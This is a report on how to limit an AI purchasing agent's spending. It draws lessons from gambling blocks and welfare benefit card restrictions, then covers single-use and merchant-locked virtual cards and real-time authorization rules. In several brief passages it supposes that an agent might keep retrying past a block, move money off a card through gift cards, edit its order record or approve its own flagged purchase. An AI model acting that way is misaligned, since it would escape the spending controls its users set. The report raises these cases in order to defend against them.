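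The benefit of friction is much less likely to carry over to agents. An agent doesn't get tired of searching, and trying another site takes it little effort. Suppose one gambling site in 50 sends a code that gets past the block. Someone who tries three sites at random has about a 6 percent chance of finding one, while an agent that tries 50 has about a 64 percent chance. Agents may not persist after a decline, but a block that works mainly because people give up offers weak protection against an agent that keeps trying.

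A cooling-off period can give a person time to step in, but the delay alone won't stop an agent, which can schedule its next attempt for after the period ends. If an agent asks to remove a gambling block on Friday evening, a 72-hour delay gives the manager until Monday evening to see the request and cancel it. For this to work, the bank has to notify someone other than the agent, and the agent must not be able to approve the change or delete the message.

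## Testing a category block: restrictions on welfare cash-benefit cards

British bank customers choose their own gambling blocks, but welfare programs in the United States and Australia have imposed similar limits on recipients' cards. These programs are a closer test of limits on a purchasing agent, which doesn't choose its limits either.

Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) is an American program that gives cash to poor families with children. The federal government funds part of it through grants, and the states run it. Most states load the money onto an electronic benefit transfer (EBT) card that works at cash machines and shop tills. Some use prepaid cards on the Visa or Mastercard network instead.

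### What the 2012 law restricts

In February 2012, after news reports of recipients withdrawing benefits at casinos, Congress required states to stop TANF cards from being used in three kinds of place. A House committee had claimed that recipients withdrew nearly $5 million from casino cash machines in California between 2007 and 2010, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, sets out the law's definitions in *TANF Electronic Benefit Cards* (2012):

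- A liquor store is a shop that sells "exclusively or primarily intoxicating liquor." A grocery store that sells both liquor and staple foods doesn't count.
- The law bars casinos and gaming establishments without defining them. It exempts grocery stores in the same building as a casino, and any business where gambling is incidental to the main purpose.
- An adult venue is a retail establishment with adult-oriented entertainment in which performers disrobe or appear unclothed.

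The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can cut a state's grant by up to 5 percent if the state fails to comply. Its final rule, *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Program, State Reporting On Policies* (2016), counts beer and wine as liquor but lets each state decide what "primarily" means. The rule doesn't cover online purchases, because the law refers to physical places. The American evidence is therefore of little use for judging blocks on online shops, where agents do most of their buying.

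The federal law restricts where recipients can use the card, not what they can buy. Under it, a recipient can buy whisky at a supermarket but can't withdraw rent money from a cash machine in a liquor store. GAO notes that in some rural or poor areas, a liquor store may be the only place to get cash. HHS still doesn't let states allow withdrawals there, so they have to arrange access to cash somewhere else.

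Some states also restrict goods. Massachusetts banned the use of cash benefits for alcohol, tobacco and lottery tickets in July 2011, but a year later the state had blocked no purchases because the card data didn't show what people bought. The Missouri Department of Social Services goes further and prohibits items that are "not in the best interest of the child or household." No card setting can apply that rule, though a caseworker might be able to.

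### How states enforce it

California blocked cash machines one at a time. Officials searched past transactions for business names containing words such as "beer" or "tattoo", checked the matches online, and asked the machines' processors to stop accepting the state's cards. By February 2012 they had blocked 6,328 of about 35,400 machines that had handled EBT transactions. Because this method relies on past transactions, it can't find a new machine in a casino until a recipient has withdrawn money there.

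Shop tills were harder to block. California hadn't blocked any by March 2012, because many tills shared identification numbers and blocking one number could have cut off other tills, even outside the state. HHS said in 2016 that states couldn't systematically block card numbers at tills. Florida may since have found a way. A governor's press release published by Flagler News Weekly in August 2026 says the state's card vendor blocks till payments and cash machines at prohibited businesses, but doesn't explain how.

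Michigan's casinos arranged the blocks themselves after a letter from the governor's office. The state's vendor then ran six searches and found no more EBT transactions at casinos, including one that had previously handled $87,340. The searches show that the block worked on those machines, but not whether recipients stopped gambling or withdrew the money elsewhere.

Pennsylvania tested its blocks by sending staff to three casinos with working cards. Some machines still accepted the cards, and the processor later blocked those machines. A company can test an agent's card the same way, by attempting a small purchase it expects the issuer to decline.

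Since January 2012, Washington State has made casinos, taverns, tattoo shops and several other kinds of business responsible for stopping their machines and tills from accepting EBT cards. Many of them can lose their license if they don't. The state had trouble with its definitions because its gaming rules initially treated toy claw machines as gambling. It also had no statewide license for adult venues, so it was unclear how to punish those that broke the rule.

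Texas used something closer to an allow list. A shop could join the state's EBT network if it was authorized to accept federal food benefits or earned no more than 10 percent of its revenue from entertainment, a category that included alcohol and gambling. Texas monitored shops by name, but officials knew of none removed for breaking the rule.

GAO concluded that methods like Washington's might be the most practical because they don't depend on unreliable transaction data. HHS's 2016 rule lets states choose their methods, but a state may rely on notifying recipients alone only when it can do nothing more. The rule allows this for purchases made in other states, on tribal land or from private bank accounts.

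Restrictions on benefits are hard to apply to private accounts because wages and benefits mix in them, and a bank can't tell which dollars a customer is spending. Benefit cards have the same problem if they also hold wages. CLASP, an American anti-poverty group, had supported letting recipients receive their wages on the cards, but says in *Recommended Standards for TANF Payment Card Contracts* that the restrictions made this unworkable. For the same reason, a company should keep an agent's restricted budget separate from money with looser rules.

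### Why category codes were not enough

States that use Visa or Mastercard prepaid cards can block merchant category codes at shop tills, and HHS reports that some do. Blocking by code doesn't work at cash machines. According to GAO, card vendors received the same financial-institution code for every machine, so a withdrawal in a casino looked the same as one in a supermarket.

The data specifications for EBT cards also didn't require full details of each transaction. California officials told GAO that their data had no code showing what kind of shop a recipient had used. One commenter later asked HHS to make merchants send the category code whenever someone swiped an EBT card at a till, so that the state's vendor could use it to approve or reject the payment. HHS declined to require any particular method.

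GAO also tested whether addresses could identify restricted places, using transactions from October 2009 to September 2010. It could match fewer than 21 percent of California's transactions and 14 percent of Florida's to standardized addresses. In New York, about 71 percent of transactions had a complete address, but at most 34.2 percent of those matched, or about 24 percent of all transactions. The overall share in Texas was about 21 percent. Some addresses belonged to a company's head office. The data may have improved since then.

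### What the audits found

The recorded share of transactions at restricted places is small. The State of Tennessee's *TANF EBT Card Transaction Monitoring*, an undated page, reports suspected violations in 0.138 percent of transactions and by 0.397 percent of recipients. Tennessee's restricted places include tobacco shops, and some of the suspected violations may turn out to be innocent.

Missouri's auditor found about 1,400 transactions worth $62,400 at about 100 prohibited venues between October 2016 and December 2017, when the state had stopped its reviews. The Missouri Times' *Audit finds lack of timely reviews of potentially inappropriate TANF transactions* puts total benefits for 2016 and 2017 at more than $73.7 million. If the state paid those benefits evenly over the two years, the prohibited transactions made up about 0.14 percent of benefits paid during the lapse.

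The New York State Comptroller's *Use of Electronic Benefit Cards at Prohibited Locations* (2017) covers about 37 million cash transactions, worth $1.9 billion, between January 2014 and March 2016. The auditors identified 15 recipients who each made 20 or more transactions at prohibited locations, including one who made 71 at the Turning Stone Casino, totaling more than $3,360. They recommended looking for repeated violations at the same location. The agency in charge disagreed with the audit's conclusions and said it already met its legal obligations.

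These low figures don't prove that the restrictions worked. Before the federal law, officials in Florida and New York had found few transactions in their own data at the locations they checked, and decided that restrictions wouldn't be worth the cost.

The figures also measure where recipients used the card, not what they bought. A $40 withdrawal at a liquor store counts as a violation even if the recipient spends the money on groceries, while a $40 withdrawal at a supermarket does not, even if the money goes on whisky.

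There appears to be no good estimate of the total cost of enforcement. HHS put the cost of the annual reports at about $54,000 for all states and territories combined, at $50 per staff hour. That excludes the cost of finding locations and investigating violations. Missouri's prohibited transactions totaled about $50,000 a year, which would pay for roughly 1,000 staff hours at the same rate. Blocking them wouldn't save the state $50,000, since the families would keep their benefits and could spend them elsewhere.

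Newer figures may take a while. HHS's inspector general announced audits of state oversight in April 2026, and *State Oversight of the TANF Cash Assistance Program* (2026) estimates that the audits will finish in fiscal year 2028.

### Cash as a way out

A card's restrictions don't apply to cash once a recipient has withdrawn it. Tennessee bars recipients from using their cards in tobacco shops but lets them use a cash machine inside one, so they can withdraw $20 and pay for cigarettes at the counter. Texas blocked its cards at cash machines, but recipients could still get cash at the tills of participating shops.

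A Massachusetts commission considered banning cash withdrawals or limiting them to half of each family's monthly benefit. It rejected both because recipients needed cash for rent and transport, and because a limit could encourage people to sell their cards. The state's vendor also couldn't enforce the 50 percent limit at the time.

Florida's newest plan leaves the same gap. On August 24, 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis announced a ban on using cash benefits to "directly purchase" tobacco, video games, spa services and other items. The state would start with shops that accept food benefits, where it already restricts soda and candy. DeSantis said Florida had already become the first state to do this, but two days later the state had not yet submitted its formal request for federal approval, according to Terminello and Berkman (2026) in *Florida Moves to Restrict TANF-Funded Purchases*.

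The average household in Florida's program receives about $250 a month. If a family withdraws $200 and spends $50 with the card, the new rules can affect only the $50.

### Australia's attempt to restrict cash

Australia's Cashless Debit Card did restrict cash. It began in 2016 in Ceduna, South Australia, and the East Kimberley region of Western Australia, and later spread to other areas. The government put 80 percent of most participants' welfare payments on a Visa debit card that couldn't withdraw cash or pay for alcohol, gambling or some gift cards. The other 20 percent went into an ordinary bank account and could be withdrawn as cash.

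Merchant-level blocking could stop the card from being used at bottle shops and betting shops, but it was harder to apply to supermarkets and pubs that sold both alcohol and unrestricted goods. Some of these mixed merchants agreed not to accept the card for restricted goods. Australia also tried product-level blocking, in which the till recognized the card and refused payment if the basket contained a restricted item. This was more precise than blocking the whole shop, but it required changes to the shop's till system.

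Supporters, including some local Aboriginal leaders, argued that drinking and gambling were doing severe harm and that restricting cash would leave more money for food and children.

Critics objected to compulsory use of the card, which applied to people with no drinking or gambling problem and fell heavily on Aboriginal communities. Only a fifth of each payment was available as cash, so participants also had less to spend on secondhand goods or at places that didn't take cards. The card also couldn't stop someone from buying permitted goods for a neighbor in exchange for cash.

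Parliament voted in September 2022 to abolish the card, which ended in March 2023. Many participants in the Northern Territory and Cape York moved to its successor, the SmartCard, which also restricts cash, alcohol and gambling. An office rarely needs an agent to obtain cash, and the agent has no rent of its own to pay, so the case for restricting cash on an agent's card doesn't depend on whether the Australian card reduced drinking or gambling.

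### Applying this to an agent's card

Someone setting limits should close the ways to turn the card's balance into cash or something like it before refining the category list. Suppose half of an agent's unwanted spending would go through those routes, and a category block stops 90 percent of the rest. Then 55 percent of the unwanted spending still gets through. Improving the block to 99 percent lowers that only to 50.5 percent. Closing half of the cash route instead, so that those purchases face the original block, lowers it to 32.5 percent.

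An agent working online can't visit a cash machine, but it can move money off the card through gift cards, wallets and money transfers, so the user should block these as well as cash withdrawals. If a shop sells gift cards alongside ordinary goods, the user can block it and lose some wanted purchases, review each basket before payment, or allow the shop with a spending cap set at an amount the user can accept losing.

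## Limiting a card to one purchase or one merchant

A category limit still lets an agent choose among thousands of shops. Single-use and merchant-locked cards restrict the agent further. Banks began offering both to online shoppers around 2000, but most of those early services have closed.

### Disposable card numbers since 2000

Many early internet shoppers were afraid to type their card numbers into websites. American Banker's *Amex Plays Hide 'N Seek Online* describes two responses from 2000. American Express was about to launch Private Payments, which would give the shopper a random number that became invalid after one purchase. Orbiscom, a Dublin software company, also let shoppers cap the amount and choose whether a number worked at one merchant or several.

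The American bank MBNA licensed Orbiscom's software under the name ShopSafe, according to Bank Systems & Technology's *MBNA Offers Single-Use Credit Card Numbers*. Citibank and Discover also became Orbiscom clients. The basic settings on today's agent cards are therefore about 25 years old.

Few cardholders used the numbers. Orbiscom said in 2004 that an average of about 10 percent of the people registered on its clients' websites used them, according to Digital Transactions' *Challenged by 3D Secure, Orbiscom Touts Proxy Numbers*. About 12 million of Discover's 50 million cardholders had registered, according to Digital Transactions' *Discover Redoubles Its Commitment to Single-Use Card Numbers* (2004). Discover didn't disclose how many used its numbers, but at Orbiscom's average rate it would have been about 1.2 million people, or 2.4 percent of Discover's cardholders.

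Creating the numbers was a nuisance because shoppers often had to download software or log in again at the checkout. Shoppers also had little to gain. AARP's *Virtual Credit Cards Tout Safety, Yet Consumers Take a Pass* notes that American law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, and most large banks waive even that.

The services closed for several reasons:

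- **American Express** ended Private Payments because too few people signed up, according to American Banker's *Do virtual card numbers represent a growing market* (2006). That article puts the closure in 2002, but Digital Transactions reported it in 2004 as a recent event.
- **Discover** announced in 2011 that it would end its numbers, telling Time that other security measures were sufficient and that fewer people used the numbers than expected. It reversed that decision but stopped in March 2014. By then Mastercard had bought Orbiscom, and Discover said it could no longer use the technology.
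- **Bank of America** ended ShopSafe in September 2019. Its notice, reproduced in Doctor of Credit's *Bank of America Discontinues ‘ShopSafe’ Virtual Credit Card Numbers* (2019), said that fraud tools, security alerts and digital wallets now gave customers better protection.

Some banks also preferred 3D Secure, the extra identity check at checkout, which Visa and Mastercard promoted with financial incentives for merchants.

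Citi and Capital One still offer virtual card numbers to consumers, but companies are now the main users. Axios' *The resurrection of virtual credit cards* (2024) names Stripe and Marqeta as the biggest issuers and describes employers giving staff card numbers that limit how much they can spend and at which merchants. By February 2026, Privacy's *How to Safely Give OpenClaw (or Any AI Agent) Spending Power* (2026) was recommending the same kinds of card for AI agents.

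The problems that deter shoppers matter less for agents because software can request a new number automatically. The user also has more to gain from a limit, since fraud protection may not cover an agent's mistake. Some bank executives say they plan to treat letting an agent use a card like lending it to a friend or relative, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026.

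### How a temporary number connects to the real account

In the early bank services, the issuer generated a temporary number and stored it with the customer's permanent one. When a shop charged the temporary number, the issuer looked up the permanent account and checked any limits on the temporary number before approving or declining the charge. After clearing, the purchase appeared on the customer's usual account. Merchants didn't have to change anything, but issuers had to pay for the conversion.

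With Stripe's wallet, Link, the shop sometimes charges a one-time virtual card, and Stripe then charges the consumer's own card the same amount to cover it. This could weaken a category block on the consumer's own card, because the bank that issued it may see a charge from Stripe instead of the shop. A small test purchase would show which name and category code the bank receives.

Refunds can also be difficult. Shops usually refund the card that paid, but AARP warns that they may offer store credit or a check instead if that card was a one-time number. An issuer that keeps the link to the real account could in principle pass on the refund, but some merchant executives told the Journal that agents' temporary cards have made returns harder to process. The office should keep the order confirmation and the last four digits of the card.

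### What counts as one use

A shop may send several requests for one order, so the card provider has to decide which ones count toward the limit. Stripe counts an approved charge above $1 immediately and ignores declined ones. A charge of $1 or less, which a shop may use to check the card, counts only once the shop captures it (claims the money). A card limited to one payment also allows only one uncaptured check. Stripe declines the next check but will still approve the real purchase.

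Privacy closes a single-use card shortly after the first successful charge above $1. A $0 check or a declined charge also closes the card, but only after 24 hours, according to Privacy's *Merchant-Locked Cards*.

| First request on the card | Stripe, with a limit of one payment | Privacy single-use card |
|---|---|---|
| Approved $138 purchase | Closes | Closes |
| Declined purchase | Stays open | Closes 24 hours later |
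| Successful $0 check | Stays open | Closes 24 hours later |
| $1 check that the shop never captures | Stays open | Not specified |
| $1 purchase that the shop captures | Closes after capture | Not specified |
| Approved $2 test charge | Closes | Closes |

The last row describes a practical problem. Spendesk's *Lifespan and FAQ of our single-use cards* says that some merchants test a card with a charge of one or two dollars, euros or pounds. A $2 test would use up the toner card's only payment, and the issuer would then decline the $138 order.

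Test charges can also use up part of the budget. If a card holds exactly $138 and the shop reserves $2 for a test, only $136 is left for the toner. Spendesk recommends a budget slightly above the purchase price, and $140 would be enough here.

A merchant-locked card works better for separate shipments than a single-use card, which the first charge uses up. If the shop charges $69 as each of the two cartridges ships, a lifetime cap of $149 would allow both charges and decline a third, provided the shop's details match the lock both times.

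Time limits also vary. Spendesk's single-use cards in Britain and the European Economic Area expire four days after the first authorization or, if unused, 15 days after someone views the card details. An agent that retrieves the details early therefore starts the 15-day period early. Spendesk's American cards can remain valid for up to four years if unused, so a user should cancel any card an agent no longer needs.

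On some cards, the single-use lock can be undone. The card provider Fluz says that anyone with access to one of its locked cards can unlock it and use it again. Fluz recommends adding a lifetime spending limit equal to the expected charge and a date on which the card locks. The agent also shouldn't have permission to unlock the card.

A single-use card doesn't limit an agent that can get another card. Link's approval step reduces this risk. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* also recommends that the agent attach an idempotency key to each request, which is a unique label for the intended purchase. If the agent retries with the same key, Link returns the original request instead of creating another. This helps prevent duplicate orders, but only if the agent identifies the retry as the same purchase and reuses the key. If it uses a new key, the customer's approval is the remaining safeguard.

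### How a lock identifies its merchant

Some cards lock to the first merchant that charges them. Fluz's *Merchant locked virtual cards* says that the first successful authorization fixes the merchant permanently. Nobody can choose the merchant beforehand. If the agent first buys from the wrong shop, the card works only there. A person can prevent this by making the first purchase.

Other providers let the customer choose the merchant in advance. Mercury's *Adding a merchant lock* describes choosing a merchant from a list when creating a card for a team member. Mercury doesn't describe the same option for its agent cards.

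The issuer needs a way to recognize the merchant on later charges, however the customer or agent chose it. Issuers usually use a network merchant ID, a name or a curated list of brands.

**Network merchant ID.** Mastercard's *Glossary* defines the card acceptor ID as a 15-character code that the acquirer assigns to a merchant. Increase, a card-issuing provider, includes this ID among its controls. Locking a card to the ID avoids confusion between merchants with similar names. But a merchant that changes acquirer may get a new ID, and the card would then decline its charges. A merchant's branches or websites may also have separate IDs.

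**Merchant name.** Privacy identifies a merchant by its descriptor, the text that names the seller on a statement. Its *Merchant Locked Cards* warns that a merchant may use slightly different descriptors for different products. In the earlier example, Harbor's move to the payment facilitator Tillway could change its descriptor from `HARBOR OFFICE SUPPLIES` to `TW*HARBOR OFFICE SUPPLIES`. A strict name lock would then decline the toner order.

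Some providers allow for variations in how a merchant's name is written. Pax2pay, which issues virtual cards to British travel companies, says in *Merchant Locking for Virtual Cards* that it treats "RYANAIR", "Ryanair" and "Ryan Air" as the same merchant. Looser matching should reduce false declines but could allow purchases from a different merchant with a similar name.

Airwallex's *Merchant Brand Controls* describes a curated, searchable list of brands, each with its own ID. Other companies sell merchant identification as a service. For example, Spade's *Merchant-locked cards* describes a system that identifies the seller during authorization and recommends whether to approve or decline the charge.

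A brand lock can keep working after a merchant changes processor if the provider recognizes the new details. It can also be too broad, as in Airwallex's example of Costco, where a brand lock allows both groceries and fuel. The customer can add a category limit to separate them. A small shop may not be on the list of brands. There appears to be no independent measure of how often these services identify the wrong merchant.

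| Method | Merchant changes processor | Merchant has several IDs or names | Merchant sells through a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | May decline, depending on what the lock recorded | May recognize only the one first used | Locks to the platform if the first purchase is there |
| Network merchant ID | Declines if the ID changes | Declines unless every ID is allowed | Declines if the charge has the platform's ID |
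| Name | Declines if the new name doesn't match | Declines variations it doesn't recognize | Declines if only the platform's name appears |
| Curated brand list | Works if the provider recognizes the new details | Works for the IDs and names linked to the brand | May identify the platform instead of the seller |

Locking the card to a platform doesn't solve the last problem, because the card then works for every seller on that platform. Before relying on any lock, the customer should ask which method the provider uses and test the card with small purchases at the intended merchant and elsewhere.

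### Toner, a subscription and a hotel room

The best type of card depends mainly on how many times the seller needs to charge it. Suppose the office also wants a $50-a-month software subscription and a $600 hotel room, with a $150 deposit due now and $450 due on arrival.

| Purchase | Single-use card | Merchant-locked card | Category-limited card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | Stops a duplicate order, but may decline a second shipment | Allows separate shipments, but needs a total cap to limit duplicates | Lets the agent compare shops, but allows other goods |
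| Subscription | Pays once, then declines the renewal | Allows renewals while the merchant's details match | Allows renewals and purchases from other software sellers |
| Hotel room | Pays the deposit, then declines the balance | Works if both charges match the lock | Works if both charges have an allowed code |

The single-use card described earlier, with its $149.99 cap and office-supply codes, suits the toner purchase. If the shop charges for each shipment, a merchant-locked card with a $149 lifetime cap is the better choice. A person should choose the shop and close the card after both cartridges arrive.

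A shop may reveal shipping or tax only after the agent enters the card details. With Link, the agent can ask to raise an unused card's limit from $138 to $147, and the customer must approve the new total. If Link can't raise the amount, the card remains available at $138 and the agent may need to start a new request.

**The subscription should go on a merchant-locked card with a monthly cap just above the price.** A $55 cap leaves room for a small amount of tax and limits spending beyond the $50 subscription price to $5 a month, whereas the earlier example allowed up to $5,000 at software sellers. The card shouldn't limit the number of payments, but someone should set a date to review whether the office still needs the service.

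Declines on this card should alert a person, because a change in the seller's ID or name could interrupt a service the office needs. If the office wants only a free trial, it can close the card before the first paid month. Consumers once used expiring virtual numbers this way, according to Axios. Closing the card doesn't necessarily cancel the contract, so the office should cancel with the seller too.

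**A category-limited card with a total cap is a good fit for the hotel.** The card should allow the category code of whoever takes the payment, either the hotel or a travel website. A $700 total cap would cover the room and up to $100 of expected extras, but the agent could also spend the money at another hotel with an allowed code.

The card should stay open until the hotel has taken its final payment. Stripe's *Customer support for Issuing and Treasury for platforms* says that an authorization normally expires after seven days but may last 31 days for hotels, so the card's end date should allow for a delay after checkout. A per-charge or total cap may not prevent a higher final charge.

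Spendesk likewise recommends recurring cards for hotels because single-use cards don't suit delayed payments. A single-use card can work if the hotel charges the full price at booking. The traveler should ask whether the front desk needs to see a physical card, since the agent's virtual card won't meet that requirement.

### Why some merchants object to one-time cards

Some merchants have complained to Visa and Mastercard that Link's one-time cards cost more to accept than the consumer's own card, according to Mint. The cards are classed as commercial, which merchants say raises their fees on average. The report relies on unnamed sources and gives no fee figures. If the difference were one percentage point, the shop would pay an extra $1.38 on the $138 toner order.

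The complaint is weaker when the buyer is a business. The office might have paid with a commercial card anyway, so an agent's commercial card wouldn't necessarily cost the shop more. When the buyer is a consumer, the one-time card can replace a consumer card that costs the shop less. But the one-time card doesn't have to be commercial, since Stripe says platforms can issue either commercial or consumer cards to agents.

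The cost arises only when the agent uses a one-time card. More than one million businesses accept Link, and when Meta's shopping assistant, Muse, buys from one of them, it can use the payment method the consumer saved with Link. At other shops, Stripe issues a single-use card for the approved purchase. A merchant could avoid some of these cards by accepting Link, but Link is also a Stripe service, so the merchant would have to adopt a product from the company whose cards it objects to. Another option is a payment credential that works only with one seller.

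## Approving or refusing each charge in real time

Someone sets the limits on a single-use or merchant-locked card before the agent buys anything. A program manager can also run its own software to answer each authorization request as it arrives. Unlike a card setting, this software can check the company's open orders. A company that issues its own cards through a platform such as Stripe can also run such software, but an office that buys a finished card product usually has only the card settings.

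### How a request reaches the company's server

Stripe first checks the balance, the card's status and the fixed spending rules. If any of these checks fails, the company's server never receives the request. Otherwise, the server has two seconds to answer before a preset fallback applies. According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, the server can attach notes to its answer, such as an order number. Stripe then sends a second message with the outcome.

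The fixed rules run first, so the server can refuse a charge they allow but can't approve one they have refused. If the toner card excludes computer suppliers, the server can't approve a purchase from one, even if the offer is good. A company that wants its server to make finer decisions has to loosen the fixed rules, which leaves the card less protected whenever the server is down.

### What the server can check

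Stripe's *The Authorization object* lists the available fields. For the $138 toner order from Harbor, the useful ones would be these:

| Information | Toner order | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | $138.00, US dollars | The final charge can differ |
| Merchant name | `HARBOR OFFICE SUPPLIES` | The wording can vary |
| Category code | 5943 | The acquirer may have chosen badly |
| Merchant ID | Harbor's ID on this network | Another network may use a different one |
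| Location | City, state, postal code and country | Parts may be missing or wrong |
| Verification results | Security code and billing address | The shop may not have supplied both |
| Network risk score | 23 | It estimates fraud, not whether the purchase is suitable |
| Card metadata | Order number, agent and allowed seller | It is only as reliable as whoever wrote it |

The metadata is the most useful item for an agent's card because the server can use it to identify the order the agent is supposed to be paying for. The company attaches the metadata when creating the card, and Stripe includes it in every later request.

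A server can easily read the wrong amount. Stripe's guide for agents shows the amount at the top level of a simplified sample message, but according to the full documentation, the top-level amount in a new request is zero and the real figure is in a section called `pending_request`. A server built from the simplified sample could compare $0 with a $149.99 limit and approve every charge that reached it. Marqeta's *Gateway JIT Funding Messages* also warns that other amount fields in its requests may differ from the sum the merchant wants.

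The server also needs a separate rule for missing values. Increase's *Real-time decisions* cautions that a result of "not checked" doesn't mean the details matched. Every verification result in Increase's simulated charges is "not checked", so a server that treats this as a failure would decline every test. *Auth Stream Access (ASA)*, the guide to a similar service from Lithic, another card-issuing platform, adds that online merchants may put a web address or phone number in the city field.

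The request doesn't contain the facts that would settle whether this is the right purchase:

- **Products and quantities.** Some merchants supply purchase details later, with the completed transaction, but the server has already answered by then.
- **The delivery address.** The address check concerns the billing address, so a parcel on its way to the wrong office can still pass.
- **Renewal terms.** A $50 charge for one month of software looks the same whether or not the agent has agreed to a year's contract.
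- **The agent's reasons.** The company can store the agent's explanation with the order, but the merchant doesn't send one.

### A decision rule for the toner order

Suppose the office has settled on Harbor and expects to pay $138. Its software creates an order record with the seller, the expected total, the $149.99 limit, the Friday deadline and the expected number of payments (one), then puts the order number in the card's metadata. The agent must not be able to edit the record or the metadata, or it could change the order to match whatever it tries to buy.

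When a request arrives, the server does the following:

1. **Find the order.** Look up the order number from the card's metadata. Decline if the order doesn't exist, is already closed or is past its deadline.
2. **Check the merchant.** Compare the merchant ID with the IDs on Harbor's earlier charges. If the ID is new, compare the name, category code and country with the order record. Decline if they don't fit.
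3. **Check the total.** Add the requested amount to anything already approved for this order. Decline if the sum exceeds $149.99. If it differs from $138 by more than $5, approve it but alert the manager.
4. **Check earlier charges.** Decline a new purchase if the order already has an approved one. Allow a request that raises the amount of the existing approval, as long as it passed the previous check.
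5. **Record the decision and answer.** Save the charge's ID with the order, so that a second request can't pass before the first appears in the records.

The addition in step 3 matters because a merchant can ask to increase an earlier approval. On Stripe, such a request includes only the extra amount. If Harbor had approval for $138 and asked for another $30, a server that checked only the $30 would approve a total of $168.

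Step 5 also has to account for repeated requests, because Lithic may send the same request twice after a connection fails. The server should recognize the repeated ID and give the same answer. If it treated the repeat as a second purchase, it would decline a charge it had just approved.

This table shows the result for three purchases. Quayside Stationers is another invented shop.

| Purchase | What the server receives | Answer | Result for the office |
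|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cartridges from Harbor | `HARBOR OFFICE SUPPLIES`, 5943, $138 | Approve | Correct |
| Cartridges for a different printer, from Harbor | `HARBOR OFFICE SUPPLIES`, 5943, $138 | Approve | Leakage |
| Correct cartridges from Quayside | `QUAYSIDE STATIONERS`, 5943, $134 | Decline | False decline |

The first two requests are identical in every field that describes the purchase, so no rule based on those fields can separate them. The third purchase is $4 cheaper and meets the manager's instruction, which allowed any office-supply shop. The server declines it because the order record is narrower than the instruction. Accepting any shop with an office-supply code would fix this, but it would also let the agent pay a fake stationer with the same code.

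The rule works better than the fixed settings in other cases. It enforces the Friday deadline, which Stripe's spending rules can't do. It also stops a duplicate order at any price, even if the agent gets a second card, as long as that card carries the same order number.

For the Quayside order, the server can decline the charge and ask a person. Stripe's public preview lets the server decline a suspicious charge and text the cardholder, who has 12 hours to confirm it before the agent tries again. Lithic's *Authorization Challenges Now Support Customer-Orchestrated Delivery* (2026) describes how the company running the card program can send the question through its own app instead. According to Lithic's *Authorization Challenges*, the server receives the person's answer when the agent retries, and then decides. The message has to go to the manager's phone, because an agent that could read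 and answer it could approve its own purchase.

### Recognizing the seller

Matching merchant names is as fragile here as on a merchant-locked card. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), a paper on training small language models to extract merchant details from transaction text, gives the example `SQ* WAL-MART #1234`. `SQ*` identifies the payment company Square, and `#1234` is a store number. A rule that requires exactly `WAL-MART` would decline this charge.

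Searching for the name anywhere in the text would accept it, but a dishonest shop could choose a name that contains Harbor's.

In Stripe's sample message, the card's metadata lists the allowed merchant as `supplier_acme`, but the charge comes from `Acme Supplies`. A server that required an exact match would decline the charge, so the company needs a table linking its own label for each supplier to the names and merchant IDs that supplier uses. A person should approve new entries, because if the server automatically added every merchant whose charge it approved, one mistaken approval would make the wrong shop a trusted supplier.

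### Deadlines and fallback on other platforms

| | Stripe | Marqeta | Lithic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 6 seconds, but 3 advised | 4 seconds |
| No answer | The company's setting applies | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Optional fallback | Preset rules, in public preview | Preset rules | None described | Approval under agreed conditions |
| Log entry for a late answer | `webhook_timeout` | `timed_out: true` | `CUSTOMER_ASA_TIMEOUT` in its test system | `webhook_timed_out` |

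Lithic's deadline is longer, but the company says merchants may cancel more approved transactions if the server takes more than three seconds to respond.

The platforms send similar information, so changing platform wouldn't reveal the wrong cartridges. Lithic, for example, lets companies attach tags to a card, much like Stripe's metadata. But the details differ enough to break a rule copied from one platform to another. Stripe's network risk score runs from 1 to 99 and Lithic's from 0 to 999, so a score of 90 is near the top of Stripe's scale but near the bottom of Lithic's. Marqeta sends a shortened version of the transaction, with fields that depend on the merchant, the network and the purchase.

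Increase also differs in checking the card's account balance after the server answers, so the company can keep that account empty and transfer $138 as it approves the toner. If the approval arrives too late, Increase declines the charge, but the $138 stays in the card's account until the company moves it back.

### Whether to approve or decline on timeout

If the server doesn't answer in time, Marqeta, Lithic and Increase decline the charge by default. Fyatu, another card provider, waits only one second and then approves it. Fyatu also approves the charge if the server returns an error or an unreadable answer, and says this is intentional.

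The right choice depends on how much the fixed rules already block. In the earlier example, there are 100 wanted purchases and 10 unwanted ones, each false decline costs $5, and each unwanted purchase costs $100. Suppose the server doesn't respond to any of these purchases.

| Fixed category list | Cost of declining everything that reaches the server | Cost of approving it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $272 | $99 |
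| Broad | $457 | $490 |

With the narrow list, about 54 wanted purchases and one unwanted purchase get past the fixed rules, so approving is much cheaper than refusing. With the broad list, about 91 wanted and five unwanted purchases get through, and the two options cost nearly the same.

Approving on timeout is reasonable for a single-use toner card with a $149.99 cap and two office-supply codes, but it's a poor choice for a reusable card that relies on the server to catch duplicates. An agent stuck in a loop could send so many charges that it slows the server down, and approval by default would then remove the check just when the company needs it. Stripe keeps the timeout choice in the account's settings, so a company with both kinds of card should ask whether each can have its own fallback.

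A late answer can also make the company's records wrong. Marqeta's *Managing Timeouts* describes a server that approves a $100 charge a few seconds after Marqeta has declined it. Under the toner rule, the server would then record the order as paid, and step 4 would refuse the agent's next attempt as a duplicate. If Stripe approves a charge without the server's answer, the order still looks unpaid and a duplicate could pass. The company can avoid both problems by updating the order from the platform's message about the final outcome.

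No fallback setting fully protects against the platform's own failures. IsDown's *Elevated Issuing API Errors* (2026) reproduces a Stripe notice about a 55-minute failure on July 17, 2026, during which companies received no real-time requests and had charges declined. The notice doesn't specify whether accounts set to approve on timeout had fewer charges declined.

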